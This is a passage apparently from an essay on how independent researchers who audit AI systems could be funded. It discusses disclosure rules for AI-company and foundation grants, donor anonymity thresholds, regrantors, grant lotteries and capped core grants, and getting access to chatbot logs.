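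Governments could make funders responsible for more of the disclosure. American drug companies have to report their payments to doctors in a public database, searchable by the doctor's name. AI companies and large foundations could report their grants, free computing and consulting fees in the same way.

Donors sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they work for a company that the recipient criticises. A disclosure rule that covered only donors who supply more than, say, 5% of a group's income would keep most of them anonymous and still identify anyone with enough influence to worry about.

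### Matching the money to the obstacle

An analyst who suspects that a chatbot gives welfare claimants the wrong deadlines first needs three months' pay, about $32,500 at an ordinary Horizon salary. Manifund's regrantors typically make first grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and can decide quickly, so they suit this stage if she knows one. If she doesn't, she has a better chance in a grant lottery, though a grant the size of the British Academy's would cover little more than a month of her pay.

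An independent researcher who has a finding and wants to hire staff will worry mainly about losing a donor. Capped core grants from several foundations would protect her best if the foundations' wealth came from different industries. If her work regularly embarrasses frontier companies, a ten-year gift or money from a levy would be safer still. She could leave public campaigning to a separate group with its own donors.

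A large donor who worries about missing good critics can give a fixed budget to each of several advisers who disagree with him, and promise not to change their funding choices afterwards. This doesn't require new laws or new wealthy donors.

A fully funded analyst would still need the chatbot's logs, and it may take a law to make the company or the states hand them over.
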